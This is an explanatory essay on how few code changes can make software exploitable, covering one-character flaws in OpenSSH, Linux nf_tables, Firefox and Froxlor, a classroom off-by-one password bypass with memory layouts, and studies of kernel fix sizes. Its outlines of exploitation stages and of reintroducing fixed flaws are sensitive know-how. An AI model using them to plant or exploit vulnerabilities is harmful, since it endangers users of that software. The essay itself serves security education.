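# How few code changes suffice to create an exploitable software vulnerability

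## Measuring the size of a change and saying what counts as exploitable

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's makers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or taking control of the machine. It can be a mistake in the design of a whole system or a single wrong character among many thousands of lines. How small a flaw can be and still be useful to an attacker affects how far people can trust code written by someone else or, more recently, by an AI system.

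Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation once asked for the smallest change to a piece of software that would create a serious vulnerability. Yan Zhu overheard the question, and the two of them decided that changing one bit, a single 0 or 1, is generally enough, as Zhu recounts in *Zero-bit vulnerabilities?* (2014). Their example came from x86, the family of processors in most desktop computers and servers. An x86 processor has one instruction for "jump to another point in the program if this number is less than that one" and another for "jump if it is less than or equal", and their codes differ in one bit.

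Zhu illustrated this with a ticket machine on a bus that rejects any ticket issued before today. If the programmer writes "less than or equal to" instead of "less than" when comparing the ticket's date with today's, the machine also rejects tickets bought today. This is not quite an example of a vulnerability, since nobody rides free. But suppose the programmer had written the same rule as rejecting any ticket with a date "less than or equal to" yesterday's. Leaving out "or equal to" would then let riders use yesterday's tickets. The two correct versions enforce the same rule and the errors are the same size, but only the second error is exploitable.

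### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

Programmers write source code as text, and a compiler turns it into compiled code, or a binary, which is a file of numbers that the processor can run and few people can read. Pierret (2022) points out in *Reproducible Builds* that people can verify the source, but they use the binary. A project keeps the history of its source as a series of commits, each of which is a set of changes.

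A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers didn't intend. Many bugs only crash the program or make it print a wrong total. A bug is a vulnerability if somebody can use it to get past a protection, and the input or program they use to do this is an exploit.

Several of the best-known small vulnerabilities involve a buffer, a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for a fixed amount of data. C, the language of much system software, does not check that a program stays within a buffer's bounds (where it begins and ends), so the programmer has to. CS 161's *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter from a university computer security textbook, gives the example of an eight-byte buffer followed directly in memory by a marker that records whether the user has given the right password. If the program copies in nine bytes without checking, the ninth overwrites the marker,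 and any value except zero lets the attacker in. If the marker were elsewhere in memory, the same ninth byte might do nothing. According to CS 161, such a useful target rarely sits directly after a buffer in practice, so attackers developed other methods that depend less on luck.

Writing nine bytes into a space for eight is an off-by-one error. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the error as using a maximum or minimum that is one more or one less than the correct value. The mistake is easy to make in C because the language numbers the places in a buffer from zero. A buffer with twelve places numbers them 0 to 11, so a loop that continues while its counter is "less than or equal to" 12 accesses memory past the end of the buffer. According to MITRE's entry, the error can crash the program, corrupt data or let an attacker run their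 own code on the machine.

### One operator on four scales

In their conference slides *Why and How of Reproducible Builds*, Schoen and Mike Perry answered Schoen's question with a real program, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. One connection can carry several streams of data, called channels, which the program keeps in a numbered table. Versions 2.0 to 3.0.2 refused a channel number if it was below zero or greater than the size of the table. They should also have refused a number equal to the size, because the places are numbered from zero and a table with ten places has no place number ten. In *OpenSSH off-by-one*, Joost Pol (2002) reported the flaw, and the developers fixed it by changing ">" to ">=".

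The compiled program reverses the test in the source code. The vulnerable version skipped the rejection if the number was less than or equal to the table size, using an instruction with the code 01111110. The fixed version skips it only if the number is less than the table size, using the code 01111100, which differs by one bit. OpenSSH's advisory prints the source change, so we can measure this one-operator change in each of the usual ways.

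| Measure | What it counts | Score for the OpenSSH fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | Binary digits that differ in the compiled file | 1, in a file of about 500 kB |
| Characters | Characters of source that differ | 1, the added "=" |
| Lines | Lines of source that differ | 1 |
| Commits | Recorded sets of changes | 1, from revision 1.170 of the file to 1.171 |

(These bits are digits in a file. They are not the bits in which information theory counts an author's freedom of choice.)

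Reversing the fix restores the vulnerability. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported from a talk on software builds that someone could use a hex editor, which alters a file's raw bytes, to fix the flaw in the binary or put it back without changing the source code.

All four scores agree here because the fix swaps one comparison for another. They usually differ. A commit can hold one character or ten thousand lines, so a count of commits is almost useless as a measure of size, though it does show how many times somebody had a change to approve. Line counts are coarse too, but people in the field do use them. On the day of Pol's advisory, Steven Bellovin (2002) told a mailing list for users of the NetBSD operating system that he would apply "the one-line patch".

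Counting changed bits is an awkward way to measure a change, though it looks exact. Schoen and Perry point out that compiling the same program twice often produces two different binaries, even on one computer. Pierret lists some of the causes, including timestamps and the order in which the build tools read files. Unless a project has made its builds reproducible, so that the same source always gives the same binary, one meaningful changed bit is hard to distinguish from the many accidental ones.

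Counting fixes can also mislead because a fix may leave the code vulnerable, as happened with this line of OpenSSH. Attila Nagy, replying to Pol's advisory on the Bugtraq security mailing list, traced the line back to June 2000. Until then, the check had joined its two conditions with "and" instead of "or", so it rejected only numbers that were both below zero and greater than the table size. No such number exists, so the check never rejected anything. Somebody corrected the operator, which took two characters on one line. The line still needed one more character to be safe, and nobody added it for twenty months.

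### Distance, density and the rest of the attack

Let P be a safe program, N(k) the set of programs exactly k changes away from P, and E the set of exploitable programs. The distance of P is the smallest number of changes that can make it exploitable, which is the smallest k for which N(k) contains a member of E. The density at k is the fraction of programs in N(k) that are also in E.

OpenSSH illustrates the difference between distance and density. A 500 kB file holds about four million bits, so about four million variants of the fixed program differ from it by one bit. At least one of them, the version with Pol's flaw, is exploitable. If the fixed program was otherwise safe, its distance is one, but its density at one bit could be anything from one in four million upwards. A famous one-bit hole is therefore poor evidence that programs in general are fragile. To measure density, researchers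 have had to flip bits in real programs and count how many of the results are exploitable.

In the same post, Zhu agreed that changing one bit was enough, then wondered whether a program with no changes at all could be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another. It trivially could if the second machine already had a virus, so Zhu required the two machines to start in identical states and take no input from other computers. Under those conditions, only chance can make them behave differently. A program might misbehave whenever a truly random generator produces the letter A, or a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the hardware while the program runs. In 2000, 60 customers reportedly told Sun Microsystems, a server maker, about bit flips caused by background radiation, which averaged one per processor per year.

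Zhu then imagined a secure-connection library that checks whether a website's certificate is genuine. The library works correctly as shipped, but flipping any one of its bits makes it accept every invalid certificate. Whether or not this should be called a zero-bit backdoor, its distance is one, the same as for OpenSSH, and its density is 100 per cent. Distance matters most when an attacker can choose which bit to change, so the two programs are equally good targets for that attacker. Density matters most when the attacker has to wait for an accidental change, in which case only Zhu's library is a worthwhile target.

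Neither number measures the work that remains once the flaw is in place. In OpenSSH's case, Pol reported that a user with an account on the machine could gain root, the account with full control over it. He wrote that whether someone without an account could do so "has not been proven", but he did not rule it out. A hostile server could also attack a vulnerable client that connected to it. Besides the one-bit change, an attacker therefore needed a working exploit and either an account or a victim who would connect to a hostile server.

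*Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Thomas Dullien, 2017) gives an exact account of what writing an exploit involves. It treats a program as an imitation of the ideal machine its developer had in mind, which has a definite set of states and security properties such as "nobody obtains a secret without knowing or guessing its password". A bug can put the real program into a state that the ideal machine does not have, which Dullien calls a weird state. The program keeps processing input by rules meant for other states, so the attacker's inputs act as instructions to an unintended computer. To exploit the bug, an attacker chooses a starting state, gets the program into the weird state, and then supplies inputs that break a security property. If no such inputs exist, the bug is not exploitable.

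Dullien wrote two versions of a small server to show that the same small change can be exploitable in one program but not in another. The server stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and returns a secret to anyone who sends its password. One version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from end to end. The other is faster and keeps them in linked lists, where each entry holds the location of the next. Dullien assumed that an attacker could stop the server at any moment, flip any one bit of its memory outside a few protected cells, and let it continue. Against the linked lists, one flip is enough to extract another user's secret. Against the array, Dullien proves that the flip helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra ordinary exchanges with the server would, which is negligible when a password has 2^32 (about four billion) possible values.

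Dullien's proof relies on lemmas that he leaves the reader to check against the code, and its attacker can flip bits only in the server's data, not its instructions. Changing an instruction could presumably make the array version exploitable too, for instance by removing the password check. The proof is about damage to a running program's memory, so it does not measure distance in the sense above. But it does show that the size of a disturbance does not determine whether an attacker can use it.

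### Exploitable by whom, and where

A flaw like the one Dullien built deliberately had already occurred by accident in wu-ftpd, a program for serving files over the internet. Purczynski and Niewiadomski (2003), in *wu-ftpd fb_realpath() off-by-one bug*, found that the program miscounted the length of a file's path by one, so the longest path it accepted ran one byte past the end of a buffer. They used that overflow to take full control of a Linux machine running kernel 2.4.19. On some older kernels, the same source code was probably harmless. Those kernels set the maximum path length to 4,095 characters, so the compiler added one spare byte to the buffer to round up its size, and the overflow fell into that byte.

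Przemyslaw Frasunek (2003), replying to them on Bugtraq, added that a newer compiler probably had the same effect, because it spaced the program's variables differently and the stray byte missed the value that an attacker would need to corrupt. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, confirmed the flaw in several BSD operating systems, which shared the faulty function. The version of wu-ftpd that gave an attacker root and the version that did not differed by zero characters of source. Somebody reading the source alone therefore could not have said whether the program was exploitable, although this does not solve Zhu's puzzle, since the compiled files differ.

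They also could not have said who could exploit the flaw. The attacker had to be a user with an account, or an anonymous visitor on a server that let anonymous visitors write files. A server that didn't let them write files had the same flaw, but far fewer people could exploit it. "Exploitable" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a specific compiled program, the system it runs on and the people who can reach it.

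Even with all that filled in, it is easier to show that a flaw is exploitable than to show that it is not. A working exploit is enough to prove exploitability, while ruling it out requires an argument that covers every weird state the program could enter and everything that could follow. Dullien lists cases, in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server among others, where much of the profession was wrongly convinced that a memory error was useless to attackers. In a keynote talk, Dullien gave "just a single bit error, and hence not exploitable" as an example of a claim that nobody can assess without a definition of an exploit. Frasunek was right to say "probably", given what he had tested.

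The people who maintain large programs have mostly stopped trying to decide case by case which bugs are exploitable. CS 161 teaches students to assume that any buffer overflow is exploitable. The Linux kernel's *CVEs* page, which explains how the project assigns numbers in the public register of known vulnerabilities, warns that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, and that this is often not evident even to the people fixing it. The kernel's developers therefore assign a number to any bugfix they identify as a possible security issue, and leave users to work out whether the flaw matters on their own machines.

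## Single characters that opened security holes

Off-by-one errors are easiest to follow in a small program, such as the one in Secgroup's *Task 1*, an exercise from a computer security group at Ca' Foscari University of Venice. The program asks for a password and prints "Authenticated!" or "Wrong password!". The right password has eight characters, and C marks the end of text with a zero byte, so the program sets aside a nine-byte buffer for what the user types. A four-byte variable called auth comes directly after the buffer in memory. It starts at zero, and the program sets it to 1 if the password is right.

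A loop fills the buffer one character at a time. On each pass it stores the next character, checks whether that character was the Enter key, and only then checks whether its counter is still less than 9. When the counter reaches 9, the loop stores a tenth character before the counter check stops it. The buffer's positions run only from 0 to 8, so the tenth character goes into the first byte of auth.

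Here is the memory in each case, with every byte written as a two-digit hexadecimal number (the letter A is 41):

| What the user types | Nine bytes of the buffer | Four bytes of auth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 00 | None |
| The right password | 73 32 64 38 32 31 52 54 00 | 01 00 00 00 | Authenticated |
| Eight As | 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 00 | 00 00 00 00 | Wrong password |
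| Ten As | 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 41 | 41 00 00 00 | Authenticated |

In the last row, auth holds 65 instead of 0 or 1. The program only checks whether auth is zero, so it lets the user in. Nine As would not have worked. The newline from the Enter key would have landed in auth, but the program's next line replaces a trailing newline with a zero, which restores auth's original value. A tester who tried a password one character too long would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

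The corrected loop has the same two conditions in the opposite order, so it checks the counter before storing anything. The fix neither adds nor removes characters.

To make the attack work, Secgroup had to switch off a protection in the compiler, gcc, which normally rearranges a function's variables so that an overflowing buffer does not run into a variable like auth. Another common defence, in which the operating system puts the program's variables at different addresses on each run, was still on. It made no difference because auth was always nine bytes after the start of the buffer. Secgroup then sets students a harder version, in which auth is a single byte and has to equal exactly 1. Typing As no longer works, but the attacker chooses the stray byte and can set it to 1.

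### From one byte to the whole machine

Real programs rarely contain a target as convenient as auth, but they keep many other values in memory that control what they do next. These include buffer lengths, counts of things in use, and pointers, which are numbers that give the location of something else in memory.

A stray byte that overwrites the lowest byte of a pointer can shift the pointer's target by up to 255 bytes. If the attacker's data is at the new address, the program reads it as one of its own records. The attacker, who previously controlled one byte, now controls any pointers and lengths in that record. With a false pointer, they may be able to read memory they should not see or make the program write to an address they choose. The final write takes control of the program by changing something like the record of which user is running it or the address of the next instruction.

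At every step, the program does its normal work on false information. In Dullien's terms, the stray byte puts the program into a "weird state", and the attacker's later inputs complete the attack. How much control the attacker gains depends on what the program was allowed to do. A flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can give them control of the whole machine.

Nikolenko's *CVE-2016-6187*, titled with the flaw's number in the public register of known vulnerabilities, describes exploiting an off-by-one error in the Linux kernel. The error affected only distributions that enable AppArmor, a Linux security feature, by default. Ubuntu is one of them, but Nikolenko couldn't find an Ubuntu kernel with the flaw and had to compile a vulnerable one, version 4.5.1, to attack.

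Attackers can also make a program rely on false records without an overflow. If a program frees a piece of memory and later uses a pointer to it, it has a use-after-free error. An attacker who gets their own data into the freed memory is in much the same position as one who has altered a pointer. Two one-character mistakes that became public in 2026, one in the Linux kernel and one in Firefox, each led to a use-after-free error.

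### An exclamation mark in Linux and an ampersand in Firefox

The Linux flaw, CVE-2026-23111, was in nf_tables, the part of the kernel that handles firewall rules. Administrators write chains, which are lists of rules for network packets, and maps, which send packets to different chains. A map can include a catchall element for packets that match nothing else in it. The kernel counts the references to each chain and deletes a chain only if its count is zero.

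Deleting a map deactivates its elements and lowers the counts of the chains they point to. If the deletion is part of a larger set of changes that fails, the kernel has to undo it by finding the inactive elements, reactivating them and raising the counts again. One function does this for ordinary elements and another for catchall elements. OSV's *CVE-2026-23111* (2026) includes a comparison of the two by the kernel's developers. The function for ordinary elements correctly skips any that are already active. The catchall function had an exclamation mark, which means "not" in C, in front of the same test, so it skipped the inactive elements and processed the active ones.

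Each failed deletion therefore permanently lowered the count by one. Once it reached zero, the kernel would delete the chain while catchall elements still pointed to it. The fix was to remove the exclamation mark.

Ordinary users cannot normally change firewall rules. However, many Linux systems let them use user namespaces, which are isolated environments where they have some of an administrator's powers. From there, they could reach the faulty function and become root. One commenter on Slashdot's *High-Severity Vulnerability In Linux Caused By a Single Errant Character* had left user namespaces out of their kernels. Those kernels would still have contained the erroneous exclamation mark, but ordinary users could not have reached it this way.

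According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-23111*, a security fix introduced the mistake, which stayed in the kernel's long-term branches for two years. Kernel developers maintain several older versions and copy important fixes into each, so the one wrong character spread widely. OSV lists more than 300 affected versions, from 4.19.316 to 6.3.13.

Exploiting the single-character bug still took work. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-23111* dates the patch to 5 February 2026 and the first public exploit, by the security firm FuzzingLabs, to 16 April, ten weeks later. Another firm, Exodus Intelligence, published a full walkthrough on 8 June, and its exploit works on Debian and Ubuntu. OffSeq lists the stages of a later exploit: it locates the kernel in memory, gains the ability to read any part of that memory, traces the kernel's data structures, and strings together fragments of the kernel's existing code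 to gain root access.

The Firefox mistake involved a marker bit in a memory address. Web pages can include programs in WebAssembly, a compact format that browsers run nearly as fast as ordinary software. While such a program runs, Firefox's garbage collector clears out unused memory, and it sometimes moves data to do so. When it moves a large array (a numbered list of values), it leaves the new address, called a forwarding address, in the old place. These addresses are always even, so their last bit is always 0, and Firefox sets that bit to 1 to mark the value as a forwarding address.

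To set the marker, the code should have combined the address with the number 1 using "|" ("or"), which gives a 1 wherever either number has one. The developer instead typed "&" ("and"), which gives a 1 only where both numbers have one. An address ending in the bits 1000 should have become one ending in 1001, but "&" turned every bit into 0, so Firefox stored zero. When Firefox later found no marker, it treated the array as a small one with a different layout, failed to update its pointer, and kept using the old memory.

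*Why this Firefox "0-day" matters even if you don't run Nightly*, by the security company Penligent, shows both versions of the line. Directly above the line was a comment, a note for human readers, that described the code as storing the address "with bit 0 set". Penligent thinks the comment helped the mistake get past reviewers because they saw what it had led them to expect, which is a plausible guess.

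IlSoftware.it's *Firefox, una sola lettera nel codice apre la strada a un bug* describes four conditions that had to coincide for an attack to work. The WebAssembly program had to be running in Firefox's fastest mode, its array had to be large enough for separate storage, the garbage collector had to run while the program was using the array, and something else had to reuse the old memory immediately. An attacker who met these conditions could run code in the process that displays web pages. Browsers usually confine that process, so the attacker would probably have needed a second flaw to take over the computer.

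A developer introduced the typo on 19 January 2026, and Mozilla fixed it on 9 February by adding a check that the bit is free before the code sets it. The mistake reached only Nightly, the test version of Firefox. Mozilla restricts access to its two reports on the flaw, so the account of how to exploit it depends on the researcher who found it. Anyone can see the faulty line and the fix in Firefox's source code.

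### An equals sign in Froxlor

Corrupted memory is not a necessary part of the story. Froxlor, a program for administering servers, is written in PHP, a language that does not let programmers run off the end of a buffer in the way C does. In PHP, as in C, "=" stores a value and "==" asks whether two values are equal. A line in Froxlor's input checks had "==" where it needed "=". It made a comparison and nothing came of the answer. NVD's *CVE-2026-26279* (2026), the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, files the mistake under a standard heading, "Comparing instead of Assigning". (In 2003 someone tried to plant the opposite mistake in Linux on purpose.)

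As a result, Froxlor stopped checking the format of anything entered in a settings field for an email address. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-26279* (2026), an administrator of the Froxlor panel could then save any text as the panel's own email address. A scheduled job later inserted that text into a command that it ran as root. Froxlor restricted which characters such a command could contain, but it specifically allowed "|", which on a command line passes the output of one command to another. An administrator could therefore run their own commands as root.

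The single character created this hole only in combination with two existing weaknesses. Froxlor already inserted a setting into a command run as root, and the filter on that command let a dangerous character through. If the email check had worked, those weaknesses might have stayed harmless for years. The attacker also had to be an administrator of the panel already, so this hole is much narrower than the one in Linux, which any local user might be able to exploit. Debian's *CVE-2026-26279* lists 2.3.4 as the first fixed version.

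### A faulty line that came with its own test

Another flaw in Firefox's handling of WebAssembly arrays, CVE-2025-13016, did reach the public. It involved one statement, rather than one character, that copied an array into a buffer. The developer calculated the array's end in bytes, but the code copied by element, and each element here was two bytes long. An array of 50 elements takes up 100 bytes, so Firefox wrote 100 elements into a buffer with room for about 49. The statement also started copying eight bytes too early.

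Igor Morgenstern of the security company AISLE reported the flaw after the company's AI analyser found it. In his report, part of Mozilla's *Stack buffer overflow in StableWasmArrayObjectElements inline array copy*, he calculated that the copy ran about 102 bytes past the end of the buffer and that an attacker could choose most of those bytes.

Mozilla introduced the faulty statement in April 2025 while fixing a different bug, which Kustermann had reported in *Possible optimization bug in WasmGC implementation of Firefox*. Kustermann's test program should have run for more than two seconds, but it sometimes finished in 0.4 seconds and sometimes printed no result. The engineer who reviewed and approved Mozilla's change knew the code well enough to write the eventual fix in October, so the mistake is hard to blame on an unqualified reviewer.

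Mozilla had also added a test for the repaired code in the same commit. The faulty copy runs only when Firefox's first attempt to create a piece of text fails, usually because memory is short, and the test forced such failures. AISLE's *A High-Severity WebAssembly Boundary Condition Vulnerability in Firefox* explains why the test still missed the overflow. The test compared only four characters of output, so it could not detect damage further along. Most of its successful runs took the fast route, which avoids the faulty copy. A small overflow also often causes no visible trouble unless the tester runs a tool that detects writes outside a buffer. Morgenstern's own test program showed the overflow when run with such a tool.

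The flaw's severity is less certain than AISLE's account suggests. AISLE, which sells the analyser, states that the flaw "enabled arbitrary code execution". In Mozilla's record, the engineer assessing the patch guessed that an attacker could work out an exploit from it "somewhat easily", but he did not know how reliably anyone could make the garbage collector run at exactly the right moment. Morgenstern's report demonstrated the overflow, and a second program showed wrong data, but neither was a complete attack. Mozilla still rated the flaw as high severity, which seems right because it is hard to prove that a flaw is not exploitable.

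Mozilla's engineers also discussed hiding the fix inside a larger reworking of the same code, because a patch that changes only a few lines would show attackers where to look before users had updated.

The flaw was probably in every ordinary release from 139 to 144, though the sources disagree about which versions were affected. AISLE lists 143 to early 145 and the extended-support versions 140.0 to 140.4, and says no version before 143 had the flaw. But the extended-support version 140 comes from the ordinary version 140, and Mozilla's record places the April repair in version 139. Mozilla's later record starts at 143, perhaps because older versions no longer received updates by then.

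### What the characters did

The table puts these cases next to the OpenSSH error of 2002.

| Flaw | The change | What it disabled | What an attacker could gain | How long it lasted | In a public release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | ">" for ">=" | The upper limit on channel numbers | Root, for a user with an account | At least 20 months, until 2002 | Yes, 2.0 to 3.0.2 |
| Linux nf_tables | An extra "!" | The step that restores a chain's count | Root, for a local user on many systems | About two years, until February 2026 | Yes, in several branches |
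| Firefox, January 2026 | "&" for "\|" | The marker on a forwarding address | Code running in the page-display process | Three weeks | No, Nightly only |
| Froxlor | "==" for "=" | The format check on email settings | Root, for an administrator of the panel | Until version 2.3.4, early 2026 | Yes |
| Firefox CVE-2025-13016 | An end point in bytes instead of elements | The limit on how much to copy | Corrupted memory, possibly code execution | Six months until discovery, seven until the fixed release | Yes |

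All five mistakes affected a decision. In two of them, the wrong character was in the check that made the decision, which was whether to reject a number in OpenSSH and whether to skip an element in nf_tables. In the other three, it changed a value that a later step relied on. For example, Firefox's "&" erased a marker that another function would read, and Froxlor's "==" failed to set a value that the email check needed.

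Such decisions take very few characters to write in programming languages. In C, "less than" (`<`) and "less than or equal to" (`<=`) differ by one character, and so do a condition and its opposite (`x` and `!x`). The compiler usually accepts either version because both are valid code. A typo in a variable name would more often stop the program from compiling, and the programmer would find out within seconds.

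Some commenters on Slashdot's story thought the fuss about one character was silly. They pointed out that an exclamation mark means "not", and that putting "not" in front of a condition reverses it, so a large effect should be expected. One wrote that the number of wrong characters is not a useful measure of what a program means. The count does depend on the notation as much as on the mistake. Python writes the same operator as "not", so the same mistake there would take three characters and a space, and it would be just as dangerous.

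The count still gives a rough idea of how easily a person might overlook a mistake, which matters if people rely on review to catch it. It is only rough because the surrounding code can also expose or hide the mistake. A reviewer could have caught the nf_tables error by comparing it with a correct version elsewhere in the same code, while the Firefox typo had a comment above it that made it look right.

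In all of these cases, normal use also failed to reveal the mistake. An honest OpenSSH client does not ask for a channel that doesn't exist. Most Froxlor administrators type a real email address, which would pass whether or not the check was working. The other three mistakes did damage only after a failed deletion or when the garbage collector ran at the wrong moment. If the exclamation mark had reversed a test that every packet goes through, firewalls would have malfunctioned and somebody would have noticed within hours. Mistakes in security checks are particularly likely to go unnoticed because the checks exist to stop inputs that honest users rarely send, so a broken check can appear to work until someone attacks it.

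A commit meant as a fix can introduce a vulnerability or leave one in place. A security fix introduced the nf_tables mistake, and a bugfix introduced CVE-2025-13016. OpenSSH's developers corrected one operator in a broken check but left the neighbouring one wrong. These three cases are too few to show that repairs are riskier than other changes.

### Chosen because they are striking

These cases are not a random sample, because people write about one-character flaws when they are surprising. Ars Technica's *High-severity vulnerability in Linux caused by a single errant character* (2026) calls the nf_tables mistake "a bug you don't often see", and mentions the character in its headline. One Slashdot reader searched for the flaw's number and found dozens of articles with the same angle. Other readers wondered why it was in the news in June when the fix had been out since February. The older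 examples people tend to cite, such as the missing parentheses in the X.Org display server in 2006 and Apple's duplicated "goto fail" line in 2014, are also famous because they are surprising.

The objection is correct about frequency. To say how often a wrong character creates a vulnerability, we would need to know how many wrong characters programmers type, including those that the compiler rejects, those that a test or a colleague catches, and those that stay in the program for decades and do no harm. None of these reports contains such a count. They also cannot show that small mistakes cause a larger share of vulnerabilities than big ones, because a design error spread over forty files attracts less publicity.

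The durations in the table have a similar problem, because they cover only flaws that somebody found. The Firefox typo looks like a success for Mozilla's process because a researcher spotted it within three weeks, while CVE-2025-13016 looks like a failure because finding it took six months. The table omits any flaw of the same size that remains undiscovered in a released browser.

The way these cases were selected does not weaken the claim that such flaws exist, though, because one real case is enough to establish it. If the fixed version of nf_tables is otherwise safe, its distance from an exploitable version is one change, the same as OpenSSH's. nf_tables has expert developers and many users, and those users were running the exploitable version.

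## How close ordinary programs are to exploitable ones

The one-character flaws described so far became known because they were surprising, so they are weak evidence of how close an ordinary program is to an exploitable one. A better sample would include every vulnerability that a project has recorded. The Linux kernel's records come close to this. Since February 2024, its developers have assigned their own CVE numbers, which identify entries in the public register of vulnerabilities, and they also keep data that links these entries to commits.

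Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, examined 6,464 of these CVEs across six long-supported versions of the kernel. They looked up the commit that fixed each flaw and, where they could, the commit that introduced it. They then counted the files and lines that each commit changed:

| Changes per commit | Median | Middle half of commits | Largest |
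|---|---|---|---|
| Fix: files | 1 | 1 to 1 | 27 |
| Fix: lines added | 4 | 2 to 9 | 423 |
| Fix: lines removed | 2 | 1 to 6 | 664 |
| Introduction: files | 2 | 1 to 4 | 920 |
| Introduction: lines added | 56 | 14 to 239 | 204,645 |
| Introduction: lines removed | 9 | 3 to 27 | 3,430 |

A rewritten line counts as one removed and one added, so a fix like OpenSSH's would count as one of each. The typical fix is therefore only a little larger than the famous one-character cases. It may be smaller than the table suggests, because the lowest value in every row is 1, even though fixes that only add lines remove none. If the researchers left zeros out of these counts, as they did in their charts, the true medians are lower.

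### Running a fix backwards

Przymus and colleagues studied large commits that introduced vulnerabilities and concluded that vulnerabilities "seldom originate from isolated mistakes". That seems fair as a description of how vulnerabilities enter code. Two of the researchers inspected 23 large commits by hand and found that nearly all were new features or reorganisations of existing code, and most were competent work. One commit added a filesystem in more than 24,000 lines.

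However, a large commit can introduce a small flaw. Suppose a developer adds a 2,000-line driver so that the kernel can use some device, but forgets one check. Before the commit, the kernel didn't have this flaw because it didn't have the driver, so it was 2,000 lines away from the vulnerable version. Later, somebody adds the missing check in three lines. This fixes the flaw, but deleting those three lines would bring it back.

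If k changes turn an exploitable program into a safe one, the fixed program is at most k changes away from an exploitable one, because someone could undo the fix. People go on using the fixed program, and making it vulnerable again would not require rewriting it from scratch.

This argument depends little on how tidy the fix was. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* that developers often mix a fix with unrelated edits, such as changes to formatting and comments. These extra edits make k larger than necessary, so the true distance can only be smaller. Undoing a fix can also take less typing than making it. If the fix is a four-line check that a pointer is valid, changing its condition is enough to disable it.

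Qi and colleagues also sorted the fixes themselves. They sampled security fixes until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, which took 125 cases, and ended up with seven:

- correcting a value
- giving a variable an initial value
- changing a variable's type
- enlarging a buffer
- adding or changing a lock, which keeps two parts of a program from interfering with each other's data
- adding or changing a security check
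- adding or changing a call to another function

Each of these can be a single small edit, though some real examples are larger.

An incomplete fix causes more trouble than one that includes extra changes. OpenSSH's developers corrected one operator in June 2000 but left the program vulnerable, so the "fixed" version had a distance of zero. Przymus and colleagues count each partial or staged fix as a separate observation, and some of their small fixes may also have left the program vulnerable. Undoing the last part of a staged fix should still reopen whatever that part closed, but it may not restore the whole original flaw.

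The figures for the introducing commits are much less reliable. Maintainers often combine several patches into one commit before accepting them, which makes the commit larger than any single step in the work. Many CVEs also trace back to one commit from April 2005, when Linus Torvalds moved the kernel's source into Git without its earlier history, so that commit doesn't show how developers made those mistakes.

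Finding the commit that introduced a vulnerability is also difficult. A common method takes the lines that a fix removed and looks up who last wrote them. Qi and colleagues describe a case in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing service, where this method fails. The developers fixed a memory overflow by adding a condition to an existing "if" statement to reject a length that was too small. The diff lists the old statement as removed, so the method traces the vulnerability to whoever wrote it, even though the statement was only incomplete and the dangerous code was further down. Such errors weaken the contrast between large commits that introduce vulnerabilities and small ones that fix them, but the argument about distance depends only on the sizes of the fixes.

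A more serious problem is that many kernel CVEs may not be exploitable, since the developers assign them so freely. They have published about 14 a day since 2024, compared with about 84 a year between 2006 and 2018. Outside databases give some of these CVEs severity scores. In version 6.6 of the kernel, 97 per cent of the scored CVEs are rated as having a high impact on availability, meaning they could crash or stall the machine. But 68 per cent are rated as having no impact on confidentiality, meaning they would not let anyone read protected data, and 72 per cent as having none on integrity, meaning they would not let anyone alter it. Przymus and colleagues found that these scores follow a nearly fixed template, so they are weak evidence about any particular flaw. Still, they suggest that most kernel CVEs are more likely to let an attacker crash a machine than take it over.

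The table of fix sizes includes both exploitable and non-exploitable flaws. The kernel data cannot rule out that exploitable flaws need larger fixes than the others. The nf_tables flaw shows only that some exploitable flaws do not need larger fixes.

Small fixes also occur outside the kernel, whose developers deliberately keep patches short. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019) measured 231 vulnerability fixes in npm, a large public collection of JavaScript packages. The median fix was 10 lines long. Fixes typically reached users in a release that changed 219 lines, most of them unrelated to the vulnerability.

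### Putting known flaws back

Researchers have tested the backwards argument directly, though usually their purpose was to compare fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and detect crashes. A fair comparison needs programs with known flaws, and one way to get them is to put old flaws back. *Magma* (2020) did this with 118 real bugs by undoing their fixes in newer versions of the same programs.

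Four years later, *In the Magma chamber* (2025) examined 32 CVEs in seven projects, including the database SQLite and the image library libpng. It tested whether undoing each fix would still restore the flaw after other developers had spent years changing the code around it. For every flaw, the researchers had an input that triggered it in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one, so undoing the fix at the time it was made would have restored the flaw almost by definition.

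They restored the old lines by hand in both an earlier reference version of each program and the latest version, usually from 2024. The inputs triggered 24 of the 32 flaws in the reference versions and 17 in the latest ones. Of the 15 failures in the latest versions, the restored lines broke the build in three cases, and the test input no longer ran in two. In the other ten, the program ran normally without triggering the flaw.

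The researchers then searched the history for later commits that blocked the flaws, and revived nine of the 15 by undoing some of those commits as well. They gave up on the other six because they had decided in advance to undo no more than about four commits besides the fix. Roughly half of the blocking changes improved how the program checked or processed its input, and about a fifth changed the names or types of variables.

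Later changes to a program can unintentionally increase the number of edits needed to reintroduce an old flaw. Right after the fix, one edit can bring the flaw back. A few years later, another check may catch the same bad input earlier, so someone would have to remove both checks. The program as a whole might still be just as few edits away from being exploitable, because the new code adds places where things can go wrong.

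Neither 17 nor 24 is an exact count of the flaws that could be made exploitable. The experiment may have missed some successes, because a flaw that did not respond to one old input might respond to a modified one. But the researchers also counted a flaw as restored if it produced a memory error, a hang or a similar fault, and not all of these help an attacker equally. Nine of the 32 CVEs involved an invalid "null" pointer or a division by zero, which usually only crash a program. Twelve were overflows of buffers on the heap, the memory a program requests as it runs, and these are far more useful to attackers.

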